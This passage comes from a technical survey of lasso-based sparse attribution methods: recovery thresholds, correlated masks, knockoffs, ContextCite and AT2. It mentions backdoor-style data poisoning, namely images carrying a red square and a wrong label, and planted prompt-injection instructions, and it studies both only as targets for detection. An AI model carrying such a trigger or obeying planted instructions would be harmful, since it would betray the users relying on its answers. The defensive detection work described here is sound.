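| k = 2 | 21 | 31 | 40 |
| k = 5 | 51 | 75 | 98 |
| k = 10 | 101 | 149 | 195 |

With 98 features, the lasso needs far fewer evaluations than least squares if two features matter, and about half as many if five do. If ten matter, the lasso no longer needs fewer, because least squares can determine all the coefficients from 99 masks, though with large errors when m is so close to d. With 10,000 features, the lasso needs 195 masks to recover ten effects, which is still 98% fewer than least squares needs. The ContextCite example uses 32 masks for 98 sentences, just above the threshold for three relevant sentences.

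For a hundred features, a safe budget is noticeably more masks than the formula gives. Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, an earlier version of the same work, ran simulations with 128, 256 and 512 features and 200 trials per setting. The success rate rose quickly from zero around the predicted point, but less abruptly for the smaller problems.

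The 2009 paper reports that when k is a vanishing fraction of d, every method needs a number of observations of the same order as the lasso does. If a fixed fraction of the features matters and their effects are large, an exhaustive search over all subsets can succeed with fewer observations, but it takes exponential time.

### Correlated masks

The threshold above applies to uncorrelated columns, and many attribution methods sample masks that do not have them. If some masks keep nearly everything and others nearly nothing, knowing that one feature is present makes it more likely that the others are too. For masks drawn from the Shapley kernel, the correlation between any two columns is

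ρ = 1 − 2/H(d − 1), where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n.

With 100 features this is 0.61. It also grows with d, because nearly empty and nearly full masks still make up much of the sample.

When all pairs of columns have the same positive correlation ρ and the k effects have the same sign, the sum in the irrepresentability condition is kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ). This is always below 1, so the condition holds, but the margin can be very small:

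| Masks for 100 features | Correlation | Margin, k = 2 | Margin, k = 5 | Margin, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All sizes equally often | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Shapley kernel | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Shapley kernel, mask means subtracted | −0.01 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

Chance correlations easily erase a margin of 0.11. With the correlations of Shapley-kernel masks, the variance formula from Wainwright's proof implies that recovering five effects among 100 features takes nearly 500 masks, compared with 52 for uniform masks. This estimate is rough because the proof assumes Gaussian rows, but it means that the lasso on raw Shapley-kernel masks may need more evaluations than least squares. Effects of mixed sign reduce the margin less, to 0.82 with three positive and two negative effects.

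Coefficient accuracy suffers less than support recovery. Van de Geer and Bühlmann (2009) compared the conditions on this kind of design in *On the conditions used to prove oracle results for the Lasso*. The squared restricted eigenvalue is at least 1 − ρ, or 0.39 here, whatever k is. Restricted isometry is possible only for ρ < 1/(k − 1), so at ρ = 0.61 it already fails for three features. The lasso's coefficients can be accurate on such masks even when restricted isometry fails.

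Subtracting each mask's mean from its entries removes almost all the correlation between columns. The same step eliminated the sum constraint earlier, and the responses need the same adjustment here. Each row now sums to zero, which leaves a correlation of −1/(d − 1) between columns, and the margin for five effects rises from 0.11 to 0.95.

The least-squares procedure added the equal share Δ/d to every coefficient after the fit. The lasso procedure skips this step, which would give every idle feature a nonzero attribution. Adding a constant to all coefficients doesn't change the fit, so the lasso penalty selects the constant that minimizes the sum of absolute values. If more than half of the Shapley values are zero, this constant leaves those values at zero, so the lasso coefficients are already the attributions. Because of shrinkage, they won't add up exactly to Δ. A least-squares refit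 on the selected features, with the coefficients constrained to sum to Δ, corrects this.

Shapley-kernel masks are less informative than uniform ones, even after subtracting the mean. We learn little about most features from a mask that keeps 99 of 100. In the 0/1 coding, the entries of a centered column have a variance of 0.096, compared with 0.25 for uniform masks. If the remainder is equally large for both kinds of mask, an effect must be about 1.6 times as large to be found with Shapley-kernel masks using the same number of evaluations.

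One can check the design before running the model, because the margin depends only on the masks. It is enough to draw a few hundred random sets of k features with random signs (or equal signs, for the worst case under positive correlation) and compute the largest |Σₗ aₗ·sign(bₗ)| for each set. If this value often exceeds 1, the planned number of evaluations is too small for that k.

### The remainder as noise

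The theorems of Bickel and colleagues, Zhao and Yu, and Wainwright assume that the noise is independent of the design. They do not apply directly to attribution, because the noise there is mostly the non-additive remainder, which is a function of the mask. In the earlier four-sentence prompt, for example, the remainder is 0.3 times the product of the ±1 mask entries for sentences 1 and 3.

With uniform masks, the remainder nevertheless behaves much like noise. Its product with a column averages zero over all masks, but in a sample of m independent masks the average varies around zero. The column's entries are ±1, so multiplying by them doesn't change the square of the remainder, and the sample average therefore has variance σ²/m, where σ is now the standard deviation of the remainder. Independent noise with the same standard deviation would give the same variance.

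Lecué and Mendelson (2016), in *Regularization and the small-ball method I*, turned this into a theorem. They allow the response to be any function at all and take as their target the best linear fit to it. What is left over counts as noise and may depend on the design in any way. They require independent rows with uncorrelated entries of equal variance and no heavy tails, which uniform masks satisfy. If m is at least k·ln(ed/k), where e is Euler's number, and the penalty is suitable, the error satisfies

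√(Σⱼ (b̂ⱼ − bⱼ)²) ≤ C·σ_q·√(k·ln(ed)/m)

with probability 1 − δ. Here σ_q is a measure of the size of the remainder that gives slightly more weight to large values than the standard deviation does, and C is a constant that depends on δ. The rate is the same as for independent noise. (A supplement extends the result to correlated columns.) Lecué and Mendelson give no value for C, so the theorem justifies using the lasso on a non-additive model without fixing a budget.

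The theorem bounds the size of the error but does not guarantee that the lasso gives nonzero coefficients to exactly the right features. If the error is less than half the smallest real effect, however, we can recover the right features by keeping only the coefficients whose magnitude is above half that effect.

Noise also raises the number of masks needed for the support. In the formula for Gaussian designs, it has about the same effect as σ²/t² additional features that matter:

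m ≈ 2·(k + σ²/t²)·ln(d − k) + k + 1.

Suppose the four-sentence prompt had 94 more sentences that had no effect. In the ±1 coding, sentences 1 and 3 have coefficients of 1.3 and 0.55, and σ is 0.3. If t is half the smaller coefficient, σ²/t² is about 1.2, and the lasso needs about 32 masks rather than 21.

Paired sampling would remove all of this remainder, but each pair gives only one equation, so the 21 pairs needed would take 42 evaluations. If the remainder consists entirely of products of two features, pairing is better only when σ²/t² is larger than k. With few evaluations and few interactions, single masks are better.

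### How large an effect must be

The threshold t must exceed the chance correlation between the remainder and every idle column, or the lasso selects idle features. The largest of these correlations is about σ·√(2·ln d/m), which is the source of the logarithm in the error rate. But t must also be smaller than the real effects, or the lasso drops them. *Constraints and Conditions* (2016) therefore lists a minimum effect size, along with irrepresentability, as a requirement for selecting the right variables.

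Switching a feature from removed to present changes v by twice its ±1 coefficient. Measured as this change in v, the lowest workable threshold for 98 features is 1.07σ with 32 masks, 0.54σ with 128 and 0.27σ with 512. The lasso misses an effect exactly at the threshold about half the time, so reliable detection requires enough evaluations to bring the threshold well below the smallest effect of interest. Halving the smallest detectable effect takes four times as many evaluations. In practice σ is unknown, so one has to choose the penalty from the data.

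Wainwright showed that the lasso's error is larger than that of least squares on the correct features, because the lasso shrinks its coefficients by t. A refit like LIME's removes the difference if the selection is right, but leaves any spurious effect unshrunk if the selection is wrong.

When several effects are close to the noise level, many different supports are plausible, but the lasso reports only one. For this reason, Kumar, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) sample from a probability distribution over supports in *Spike-and-Slab Posterior Sampling in High Dimensions*. Their algorithm still works with fewer observations than features, but its guarantee needs a number of observations on the order of k³ times powers of log d, so using it would lose much of the lasso's saving in model evaluations.

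Few real inputs are exactly sparse. A long prompt may contain five important sentences and dozens that each shift the output slightly. Lecué and Mendelson's theorem covers this case if the absolute values of the small coefficients sum to at most a constant times σ_q·k·√(ln(ed)/m). Bickel and colleagues give a related guarantee for predictions, but it assumes independent noise. The lasso's error on the sampled masks is close to the smallest possible sum of a sparse model's misfit and a term of order σ²·ln d/m for each feature in the model. Including a feature lowers this sum only if its squared coefficient exceeds that term, so the smallest useful effect is again of order σ·√(ln d/m).

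With uniform masks, the small effects that the lasso leaves out act as additional noise, and their squared coefficients add to σ². Suppose five sentences have coefficients of 1 in the ±1 coding, another 93 have coefficients of 0.05, and the remainder has a standard deviation of 0.3. The small effects add 93 × 0.0025 = 0.23 to the variance, which raises the effective σ from 0.3 to 0.57. Keeping the same detection threshold then takes about 3.6 times as many masks.

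## Guarantees and experiments for sparse attribution

Uniform masks suit the lasso because their columns are uncorrelated, but with many features nearly every uniform mask keeps about half of them. Some effects don't appear at that size. If ten sentences each suffice for the model's answer, a random half of the prompt almost always contains one of them, so adding another changes nothing. Masks of widely varying sizes can reveal such effects, but they correlate the columns, which makes it harder for the lasso to select the right features. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, found a way to vary the size without correlating the columns. (This is a different group from Lin, Covert and Lee.)

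### Masks with a random inclusion probability

Their method attributes a prediction to training examples. Each feature is a training example, a mask specifies which examples to train on, and v(z) is an output of the resulting model, such as the probability of a particular label. Each evaluation requires training a neural network, and d can be 50,000, so the number of evaluations is usually well below d.

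To draw a mask, one picks a probability p from a chosen distribution and then keeps each feature with probability p. The target, called the average marginal effect (AME), is the weighted Banzhaf value averaged over p. For v(z) = 3.5z₁ + 12z₂z₃z₄, with p equally likely to be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, features 2 to 4 each have an AME of 3.6, which is 12 times the mean of p². Each has a Banzhaf value of 3 and a Shapley value of 4.

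One of the paper's image datasets shows why using a single p is risky. It contained planted faulty images, and the probability of the wrong label rose from zero to one as the share of the data used for training grew from about 10% to 50%. Above about 50%, removing images at random made no difference. An individual image mattered only within the 10% to 50% range, and nobody could have known that range in advance.

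Lin and colleagues remove the correlation that a varying p creates by recoding the entries:

xⱼ = 1/(√c·p) if the mask keeps feature j, and −1/(√c·(1 − p)) if it removes it,

where c is the average of 1/(p(1 − p)) over the distribution of p. For every p, the positive and negative entries balance, so each column averages zero. Given p, the features are independent, so the product of two columns also averages zero. The constant c gives each column a variance of 1. With the four values of p above, √c is 2.28, and a kept feature has the entry 2.19 at p = 0.2 but only 0.55 at p = 0.8.

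For a given p, the average of xⱼ·v is the mean output with feature j minus the mean output without it, divided by √c. With unlimited masks, least squares therefore returns AMEⱼ/√c, and multiplying this by √c gives the attribution.

The recoded entries are bounded and uncorrelated and have equal variance, so Lecué and Mendelson's theorem applies. If k features have nonzero effects, the outputs lie between 0 and 1, and m is at least k·(1 + ln(d/k)), then some penalty gives

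√(Σⱼ (b̂ⱼ − AMEⱼ/√c)²) ≤ C·√(k·ln d/m)

with probability 1 − δ. The constant C depends on δ and on the range of the entries. The size of the non-additive remainder is absent only because outputs between 0 and 1 put a ceiling on it. Bringing the total error below a fixed level therefore takes of order k·log d masks. If the remaining effects are small rather than zero, a version of the bound still holds, but the error it guarantees can't fall below the order of their absolute sum divided by √k.

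### From average effects to Shapley values

If p is uniform between 0 and 1, every size of the set of other kept features is equally likely, and the AME equals the Shapley value. But c is then infinite and the entries have no upper limit, so the theorem no longer applies. Lin and colleagues therefore draw p uniformly between ε and 1 − ε, which gives a slightly different target:

| ε | c | Largest entry | AME of features 2 to 4 (Shapley value 4) |
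|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 4.3 | 3.64 |
| 0.01 | 9.4 | 33 | 3.96 |
| 0.001 | 13.8 | 269 | 4.00 |

As ε shrinks, c grows slowly, but the largest entry grows almost in proportion to 1/ε, and C grows with it. A second coding avoids the large entries by using √c·(1 − p) for kept features and −√c·p for removed ones, and by drawing p with an extra weight of 1/(p(1 − p)). When there are many features, p is close to the share of features the mask keeps, so this design is nearly the same as Shapley-kernel masks with each mask's mean subtracted and the most extreme mask sizes left out. The second coding gave slightly better Shapley estimates than the first.

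For any v with outputs between 0 and 1, truncating the range of p changes each attribution by at most 8ε. Together, the d errors can still have a Euclidean norm of 8ε√d, so keeping this norm small would require ε to shrink as d grows, and C would then depend on d.

The bound on the squared error therefore assumes that v is monotone, meaning that adding a feature never lowers v. The Shapley values are then nonnegative and sum to at most 1, so only a few can be large. Truncation can raise each value by at most a fraction 4ε of its size and can't make it negative. A feature with a Shapley value of zero keeps an attribution of zero, so the truncated target is at least as sparse as the Shapley values. The total error from truncation is at most 4ε + 2√(2ε) for any d.

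Few value functions are strictly monotone. For example, a misleading sentence in a prompt can lower the probability of the answer. The paper itself calls training examples with negative effects "opponents", which cannot exist if v is monotone.

### Finding poisoned training data

The main experiments planted faulty, or "poisoned", examples in training sets. In one of them, 50 images out of 50,000 carried a small red square and a wrong label, so that the trained network mislabeled test images with the same square. Given one mislabeled test image, the method had to find the training examples responsible. In three of the data sets, a feature is a group of examples, such as all the digits by one writer. Precision is the share of selected features that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned features that were selected. The number of models, listed below, was a chosen multiple of k·log₂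 d.

| Data set | Features d | Poisoned k | Models m | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 subset | 4,960 | 10 | 980 | 96.1% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 12,500 | 96.9% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 49,970 | 20 | 2,500 | 95.3% | 58.8% |
| EMNIST digits, by writer | 3,578 | 10 | 1,900 | 100% | 78.9% |
| CIFAR-10, fine-tuned | 50,000 | 50 | 18,700 | 97.5% | 87.1% |
| CIFAR-10, fine-tuned | 49,970 | 20 | 15,000 | 99.0% | 64.8% |
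| ImageNet, by web source, fine-tuned | 5,025 | 5 | 740 | 100% | 78.0% |
| Amazon reviews, by user, fine-tuned | 1,000 | 11 | 2,600 | 99.0% | 97.3% |

All rows except the last use fewer evaluations than features. The selected features are almost always correct, but recall is lower. Wainwright's formula for the noiseless case gives about 1,130 masks for recovering 50 features among 50,000, but 12,500 masks recovered only about half of them. The noise here is large because it includes the randomness of training as well as the non-additive remainder.

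Training 12,500 models at 108.5 seconds each takes about 16 days, but the same models can be used to explain any number of predictions. Fine-tuning the original model on each subset takes 7.9 seconds but makes the outputs noisier. With 20 poisoned images and 2,500 models, fine-tuning reduced recall from 58.8% to 0.8%, and it needed six times as many models to reach 64.8%.

The experiments also tested uniform masks, with p fixed at 1/2. On EMNIST, with the same number of models, recall fell from 78.9% to 7.8%. On CIFAR-10 with 50 poisoned images, recall was 3.2%, although with fewer models. Half of the poisoned examples are probably enough for the attack to work, so at p = 1/2 adding or removing a single one rarely changes the outcome.

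The same can happen in a prompt that repeats a fact. If any one of ten sentences is enough, each has a Banzhaf value of 0.002, but averaging over inclusion probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 gives each a value of 0.036. A mixture of inclusion probabilities is therefore better when a prompt may contain many repetitions.

Another comparison replaced the lasso with a difference of means, the average output with a feature minus the average output without it. At equal recall, precision on CIFAR-10 with 50 poisoned images was 28.5% for the difference of means and 88.3% for the lasso. On the Amazon reviews, it was 5.6% for the difference of means and 97.9% for the lasso. The difference of means did better only on the small CIFAR-10 subset. Regression has the same advantage over averaging estimators for Shapley values.

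### Limiting false selections with knockoffs

The precision in the table comes partly from knockoffs, a technique for deciding which lasso coefficients to believe. For each feature, one adds a fake column to the design matrix. Its entries follow the same random rule with the same p but play no part in choosing the training examples, so they can't influence the output. The lasso then fits the real and fake columns together. With b̂ⱼ for the real coefficient and b̃ⱼ for the fake one, the score of feature j is

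Wⱼ = max(b̂ⱼ, 0) − max(b̃ⱼ, 0).

If feature j has no effect, its real and fake columns are interchangeable, so Wⱼ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with Wⱼ ≤ −t therefore estimates how many features with no effect have Wⱼ ≥ t. The user sets q, the share of false selections they will tolerate. The method finds the smallest t for which the number of features with Wⱼ ≤ −t, divided by the number with Wⱼ ≥ t, is at most q. It then selects the features with Wⱼ ≥ t.

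This procedure guarantees that

(number of false selections)/(number of selections + 1/q)

is at most q on average. The extra 1/q weakens the guarantee when few features matter. At q = 0.1, a procedure that always selects exactly one feature, and always a wrong one, would satisfy it, because 1/11 is less than 0.1. Lin and colleagues used the strictest setting, q = 0, which accepts only features whose score exceeds the size of every negative score. In this limit, the guarantee means at most one false selection on average. The results agree with this. For 50 poisoned images, the reported precision and recall imply about 27 correct selections and one false one.

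Without knockoffs, the lasso on the same data had a precision of 88.3% and a recall of 60.9%, so knockoffs removed most of the false selections and a few correct ones. With fine-tuned models, knockoffs raised precision from 76.4% to 97.5% and lowered recall from 89.6% to 87.1%.

Knockoffs require no extra model evaluations. For uniform masks, the fake columns are more coin flips, so they are easy to add. Doubling the columns raises Wainwright's threshold by only about 1.4*k* masks. But the guarantee assumes that an idle feature has no effect in any context, so the procedure may select a feature whose positive and negative effects average to zero.

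A two-stage search can also use the same evaluations for both stages, whereas the preselection in *Focus-LIME* needs a second round of evaluations. In one test, the features were 307,159 Amazon users in 308 groups, with 15 poisoned users in two of the groups. Each mask first kept groups at random and then kept users within those groups. One lasso identified the suspicious groups, and a second lasso examined the users in them using the same models. With 1,588 models, this found 60% of the poisoned users with almost perfect precision, while a single lasso over all users found none. Sentences in a long prompt are similarly grouped into paragraphs, so the same search could be applied to them.

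### A lasso filter that dropped a contributor

The SHAP package can use the lasso to choose features for a later least-squares fit. Lin and colleagues compared this method with their own estimator, which uses the lasso coefficients as the attributions. They took 1,000 MNIST digits as features, 10 of them poisoned, and defined v as the success rate of the attack on test images, which was 65.7% for the full training set. They computed the reference values by permutation sampling with about four million samples.

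At small budgets, the two methods were equally accurate. As the budget grew, the error of the filtered version increased, apparently because the filter had dropped one of the ten poisoned images. If the ten share the credit about equally, each has a Shapley value of roughly 0.065, and the second fit can't assign any of that value to an image the filter has removed. The authors' estimator avoids this all-or-nothing decision, but at budgets above 50d its error was slightly higher than that of unfiltered KernelSHAP, probably because the true values were only approximately sparse.

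In a related comparison with 1,024 evaluations for the same 1,000 features, the methods that exploit sparsity identified the poisoned images better than plain KernelSHAP did. Much of the difference may come from the choice of budget, because the error of plain least squares peaks when the number of evaluations is about equal to the number of features.

### Compressed sensing on random orders

Compressed sensing recovers a sparse vector from a small number of random combinations of its entries. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, applied it to the Shapley values of training examples in three steps:

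1. Add the features one at a time in a random order and record how much each one changes v. This takes about d evaluations. Repeat it for T random orders.
2. Form M sums of the d recorded changes, each with its own random plus and minus signs, and average every sum over the T orders.
3. Among all vectors whose signed sums match these averages within a tolerance, choose the one whose departures from the equal share Δ/d have the smallest sum of absolute values.

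The method thus assumes that most features have nearly the same value and only a few differ. It also assumes that v is monotone. The changes in v as features are added in one order are then all nonnegative and add up to Δ, so each signed sum stays within a fixed range and its average converges quickly.

The theorem requires M of order k·log(d/k) and T of order log M, which amounts to about d·log log d evaluations. Permutation sampling needs order d²·log d for the same kind of guarantee. But the method needs at least as many evaluations as features, since a single random order takes d evaluations. The signed sums reuse recorded changes, so they reduce the number of orders needed but not the number of evaluations in each order. The constants are also large. For outputs between 0 and 1, a tolerance of 0.1, a failure probability of 5% and M = 100, the theorem requires about 1,800 orders, which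 is 1.8 million evaluations with 1,000 features.

Evidence for the sparsity assumption is mixed. On 1,000 MNIST images, Jia and colleagues found that most values clustered around the mean, but the 367 largest made up only half of the total. Their method needed fewer samples than permutation sampling to reach a given error, though the advantage was smaller at large budgets.

When most sentences in a prompt have no effect on the output, the equal share is the wrong starting point, because the attribution of each such sentence differs from it by −Δ/d. Lin and colleagues therefore left out the equal share when they tested the method on simulated data. With a tight tolerance, their results were then almost the same as those of plain permutation sampling, because only vectors close to the measured averages satisfied the constraint.

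### Neighboring pixels with equal attributions

The important pixels in an image usually form connected regions. *Statistically Consistent Saliency Estimation* (Luo, Barut and Jin, 2021) therefore assumes that few pairs of neighboring pixels have different attributions, rather than that few pixels matter. If s pairs differ, the attribution map has s jumps.

The perturbations are continuous noise, so there are no masks in the strict sense. Write eᵢ for the noise added to the image in evaluation i, yᵢ for the resulting change in the output and Γ for the covariance matrix of the noise. The target g is the best linear prediction of y from e, and it satisfies Γg = average of y·e. The method, called LEG-TV, solves the linear program

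minimize Σ |gᵢ − gⱼ| over all pairs of neighboring pixels,

subject to every entry of (D⁺)ᵀ·(a − Γg) lying between −L and L,

where a is the sample average of yᵢeᵢ. The matrix D turns a map into its differences between neighbors, and D⁺ is its pseudo-inverse. The constraint admits all maps that fit the evaluations well enough, and the objective selects the one with the smallest total jumps.

Luo and colleagues proved an error bound proportional to P^(1/4)·√(s·log P/m), where P is the number of pixels, so the method needs on the order of s·√P evaluations, ignoring logarithms. It recovers the map only up to a constant added to all pixels, because adding a constant doesn't change the differences between pixels.

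This bound isn't necessarily better than the lasso's. A square region of 10 by 10 pixels in a 28-by-28 image has 40 jumps, so s·√P is 1,120, which exceeds both the 100 pixels in the region and the 784 pixels in the image. The lasso's requirement grows with the number of pixels in the region, and s·√P is larger than that number for any single region that covers less than half of an image. The bound is better mainly when nearly all pixels share the same nonzero attribution.

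The covariance of the noise affects how many evaluations the method needs. Independent noise is best for an unpenalized fit, but the bound for LEG-TV improves if the noise contains sharp contrasts between neighboring pixels. One can generate such noise by drawing a random number for each pair of neighbors, adding it to one pixel and subtracting it from the other, and then adding the same small random number to every pixel. Away from the edges, neighboring pixels have a correlation of about −1/4. Changing the noise also changes the target whenever the model is not linear, so the improved bound applies to a somewhat different attribution.

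The experiment used 500 ImageNet images, the VGG-19 image classifier and 6,000 model evaluations per explanation. The features for LEG-TV were patches of 8 by 8 pixels, 784 per 224-by-224 image, so evaluations outnumbered features. LEG is LEG-TV without the penalty on jumps. The score is the share of the image that one has to alter, in order of attribution, before the predicted class changes, so lower is better.

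| How the test alters pixels | LEG | LEG-TV | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift brightness by 100 | 0.163 | 0.170 | 0.251 | 0.269 |
| Black | 0.062 | 0.056 | 0.059 | 0.111 |
| Mean color | 0.118 | 0.116 | 0.074 | 0.161 |
| Random noise | 0.069 | 0.068 | 0.060 | 0.084 |

LEG and LEG-TV differ by less than the sampling error expected from 500 images, so the penalty made the maps easier to read but not measurably more accurate. KernelSHAP did better under two of the four ways of altering pixels. These results do not test the theorem's main guarantee, which concerns small budgets.

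### The guarantees side by side

All the budgets in the table leave out constants, and in each case a suitable penalty or tolerance has to be known.

| Method | Target | Main assumptions | Budget | Error covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, AME | Average effect over random p | k nonzero effects, p away from 0 and 1 | k·log d | Root of summed squares |
| Lin and colleagues, Shapley | Shapley value | k nonzero values, monotone v | k·log d | Root of summed squares |
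| Lin and colleagues, Shapley | Shapley value | k nonzero AMEs, bounded v | k·log d | Largest single error |
| Jia and colleagues | Shapley value | k departures from the equal share, monotone v | d·log log d | Root of summed squares |
| Luo and colleagues | Best linear fit under Gaussian noise | s jumps between neighbors | s·√d | Summed squares, up to a constant shift |
| Lasso on uniform masks | Banzhaf value | k nonzero values | k·log d | Root of summed squares |

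The last row follows from Lecué and Mendelson's theorem and describes ContextCite, whose design is the simplest of all.

### ContextCite on language models

Cohen-Wang and colleagues fit the lasso to the log-odds of a model's answer under uniform masks of the prompt's sentences. In their example of 98 sentences and 32 masks, Llama-3-8B answers a question about the weather in Antarctica. Two sentences account for most of the answer, and the log-odds fall into four clusters, one for each combination of keeping or removing them. Removing both changes the log-odds by about the sum of their separate effects. The example is therefore easy, with k = 2 and a small remainder.

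For a given number of masks, the limit on relevant sentences is lower in longer documents. For a Wikipedia article of average length in the tests (166 sentences), and without noise, Wainwright's formula allows at most two relevant sentences with 32 masks, five with 64, 11 with 128 and 23 with 256.

To measure the benefit of sparsity, the paper compared the errors of the lasso and plain least squares on held-out masks, using 1,000 news articles and 1,000 questions about Wikipedia articles. The lasso predicted the log-odds accurately from far fewer masks. Part of this advantage probably comes from the peak in the error of plain least squares when the number of masks is close to the number of sentences. The news articles averaged 32 sentences, so 32 masks is close to the worst case for plain least squares. Ridge would also remove this peak, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of sparsity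 from that of shrinkage.

The main measure of quality was the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues had introduced for training data. One draws random masks, adds up the attributions of the features that each mask keeps, and computes

LDS = Spearman correlation between these sums and the actual outputs.

The Spearman correlation compares only rankings. An LDS of 1 means that the attributions rank all the masks correctly, and it makes no difference whether the outputs are probabilities or log-odds.

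A high LDS is good evidence that the attributions order the masks correctly, but weak evidence about the size of individual coefficients. For the four-sentence prompt used earlier, the target attribution has an LDS of 1 over all 16 masks, despite the interaction in the model. The lasso fit to six masks also scores 1, even though shrinkage reduced sentence 3's coefficient from 1.1 to 0.35. Plain least squares on the same six masks scores 0.97, even though it gives a coefficient of 0.60 to a sentence with no effect.

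In tests on up to 1,000 examples from each of three data sets, ContextCite with 32 masks matched or outperformed attention weights, gradients, text similarity and leave-one-out. Using more masks improved its results. Averaged attention weights did nearly as well for Llama-3-8B but poorly for Phi-3-mini. ContextCite also detected planted instructions meant to take over a model's answer. For one automatically optimized attack on Llama-3-8B, the planted text had the highest attribution in 90 of 91 successful cases. On Phi-3-mini, it had the highest attribution in 90% of 20 handwritten attacks and 85% of 22 optimized ones. Such attacks are nearly ideal for the lasso because a single source determines the answer.

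ContextCite had a lower LDS for single words than for sentences, but it still matched or beat the other methods on DROP, a reading-comprehension data set. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons for the lower LDS: an answer may depend on many words, and words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do. The first raises k, and the second raises the non-additive remainder. More masks help with both, but they can't make the linear surrogate itself more faithful.

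### Learning one surrogate for many prompts

A follow-up by Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, avoids a separate regression for each prompt. The method, AT2, computes the attribution of source j as

bⱼ = Σₕ θₕ·aₕⱼ,

where aₕⱼ is the attention that head h pays to source j while the model writes the answer. (An attention head is a component of a language model that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one.) The weights θₕ are the same for all prompts. AT2 learns them in advance by evaluating random masks on a set of training prompts and choosing the weights that best predict the outputs.

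The number of unknowns is then the number of heads, such as 1,024 in a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, and does not depend on prompt length. The evaluations from all training prompts help determine these unknowns. A new prompt needs no masks because the model already computes its attention weights while generating the answer. This makes it practical to use tokens as sources and lets a user trace an answer back to the reasoning that the model wrote before it.

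AT2 performed about as well as methods that evaluate many masks for every prompt, with much less computation. It needs the model's attention weights, which most paid interfaces don't expose. It replaces the sparsity assumption with the assumption that the same attention heads are informative for every prompt. No theorem guarantees recovery under that assumption, so evaluating some random masks and computing the LDS is worthwhile for an unusual prompt.

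## Setting the penalty, and what the LIME and SHAP packages do

The guarantees for the lasso assume a suitable penalty λ, which the user has to find. Increasing λ removes more features, including idle ones, but also shrinks the estimated effects of those that remain. Many users don't choose λ themselves because they rely on a package's default settings. By default, LIME doesn't run a lasso, and SHAP gives nonzero attributions to at most ten features.

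### Soft thresholding

With uncorrelated columns in the ±1 coding, as noted earlier, the lasso moves every least-squares coefficient βⱼ toward zero by t = λ/(2m) and stops at zero. In this case the objective, divided by 2m, splits into a separate term ½(bⱼ − βⱼ)² + t·|bⱼ| for each feature, and each term is smallest at

bⱼ = sign(βⱼ)·max(|βⱼ| − t, 0).

Statisticians call this soft thresholding. Applied to the least-squares coefficients (5, 1, 0.3), it gives the following:

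| Threshold t | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every coefficient that stays nonzero shrinks by the same amount, so small ones lose a larger share. At t = 0.5, feature 1 loses 10% and feature 2 loses half, so feature 1 looks nine times as important as feature 2 instead of five times. Ridge would multiply all three coefficients by the same factor and preserve their ratios.

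Software differs in how it scales the penalty. The lasso objective in scikit-learn's *sklearn.linear_model.lars_path* divides the squared error by 2m, so its penalty parameter α equals t in the ±1 coding. With 0/1 masks, the centered columns have a variance of 1/4, so the threshold rises to 4α. Setting α = 0.01 then removes every feature that changes the output by less than 0.04, which is four percentage points if the output is a probability but negligible if it is a log-odds.

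### Choosing λ

The theoretical threshold of about σ·√(2·ln d/m) requires an estimate of σ, the standard deviation of the remainder. One can start with the standard deviation of the outputs, which is too large, and then alternate between selecting features and measuring what a refit on them leaves unexplained. Take the four-sentence prompt with 94 idle sentences added, and 32 masks. The outputs have a standard deviation of 1.44, so the first threshold is 0.77 and only sentence 1 passes. A refit on sentence 1 leaves a residual of 0.63, which lowers the threshold to 0.34 and lets in sentence 3. The residual then drops to 0.30, the true σ, and the threshold settles at 0.16. (These figures ignore chance correlations, which would blur them somewhat.)

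Cross-validation needs no estimate of σ. One divides the masks into perhaps ten groups, fits the lasso on all but one, predicts the model's outputs for the group left out, and repeats this for every group and many values of λ. The minimum rule selects the λ with the smallest average squared error. The one-standard-error rule selects the largest λ whose error is within one standard error of that minimum. Pairs of complementary masks should stay in the same group. Otherwise the odd part of the remainder appears in both the training and the test data, and the chosen λ is too small.

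Two other rules, AIC and BIC, use all the masks at once and charge for each feature:

AIC = m·ln(RSS/m) + 2·(number of nonzero coefficients),

where RSS is the sum of squared residuals. BIC replaces the 2 with ln m, which is larger once m exceeds seven.

These rules can give very different explanations. Suppose that 98 features include two with large effects, that the budget is 1,000 uniform masks, and that the remainder is roughly normal. If we treat the columns as uncorrelated, soft thresholding gives the expected behavior of each rule:

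| Rule | t, in units of σ/√m | Idle features selected, on average | Change in v at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation minimum, or AIC | 1.7 | 8 | 0.11σ |
| BIC | 2.7 | 0.7 | 0.17σ |
| σ·√(2·ln d/m) | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.19σ |
| Cross-validation, one standard error | about 5 | almost 0 | 0.33σ |
| Bickel and colleagues' theorem | 8.6 | almost 0 | 0.54σ |

The minimum rule selects four idle features for each real one because it is designed to minimize prediction error. A higher threshold would shrink the two large effects, which would add more error than the eight tiny spurious coefficients do. AIC estimates the same prediction error, so it behaves the same way. BIC or the theoretical threshold is the better choice here for listing the features that matter.

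If a least-squares refit follows the lasso, cross-validation should cover the selection and the refit together. The refit undoes the lasso's shrinkage of the selected coefficients, so a higher penalty no longer worsens the fit until it starts to exclude real features. Cross-validation error is therefore lowest with fewer features than it would be without the refit.

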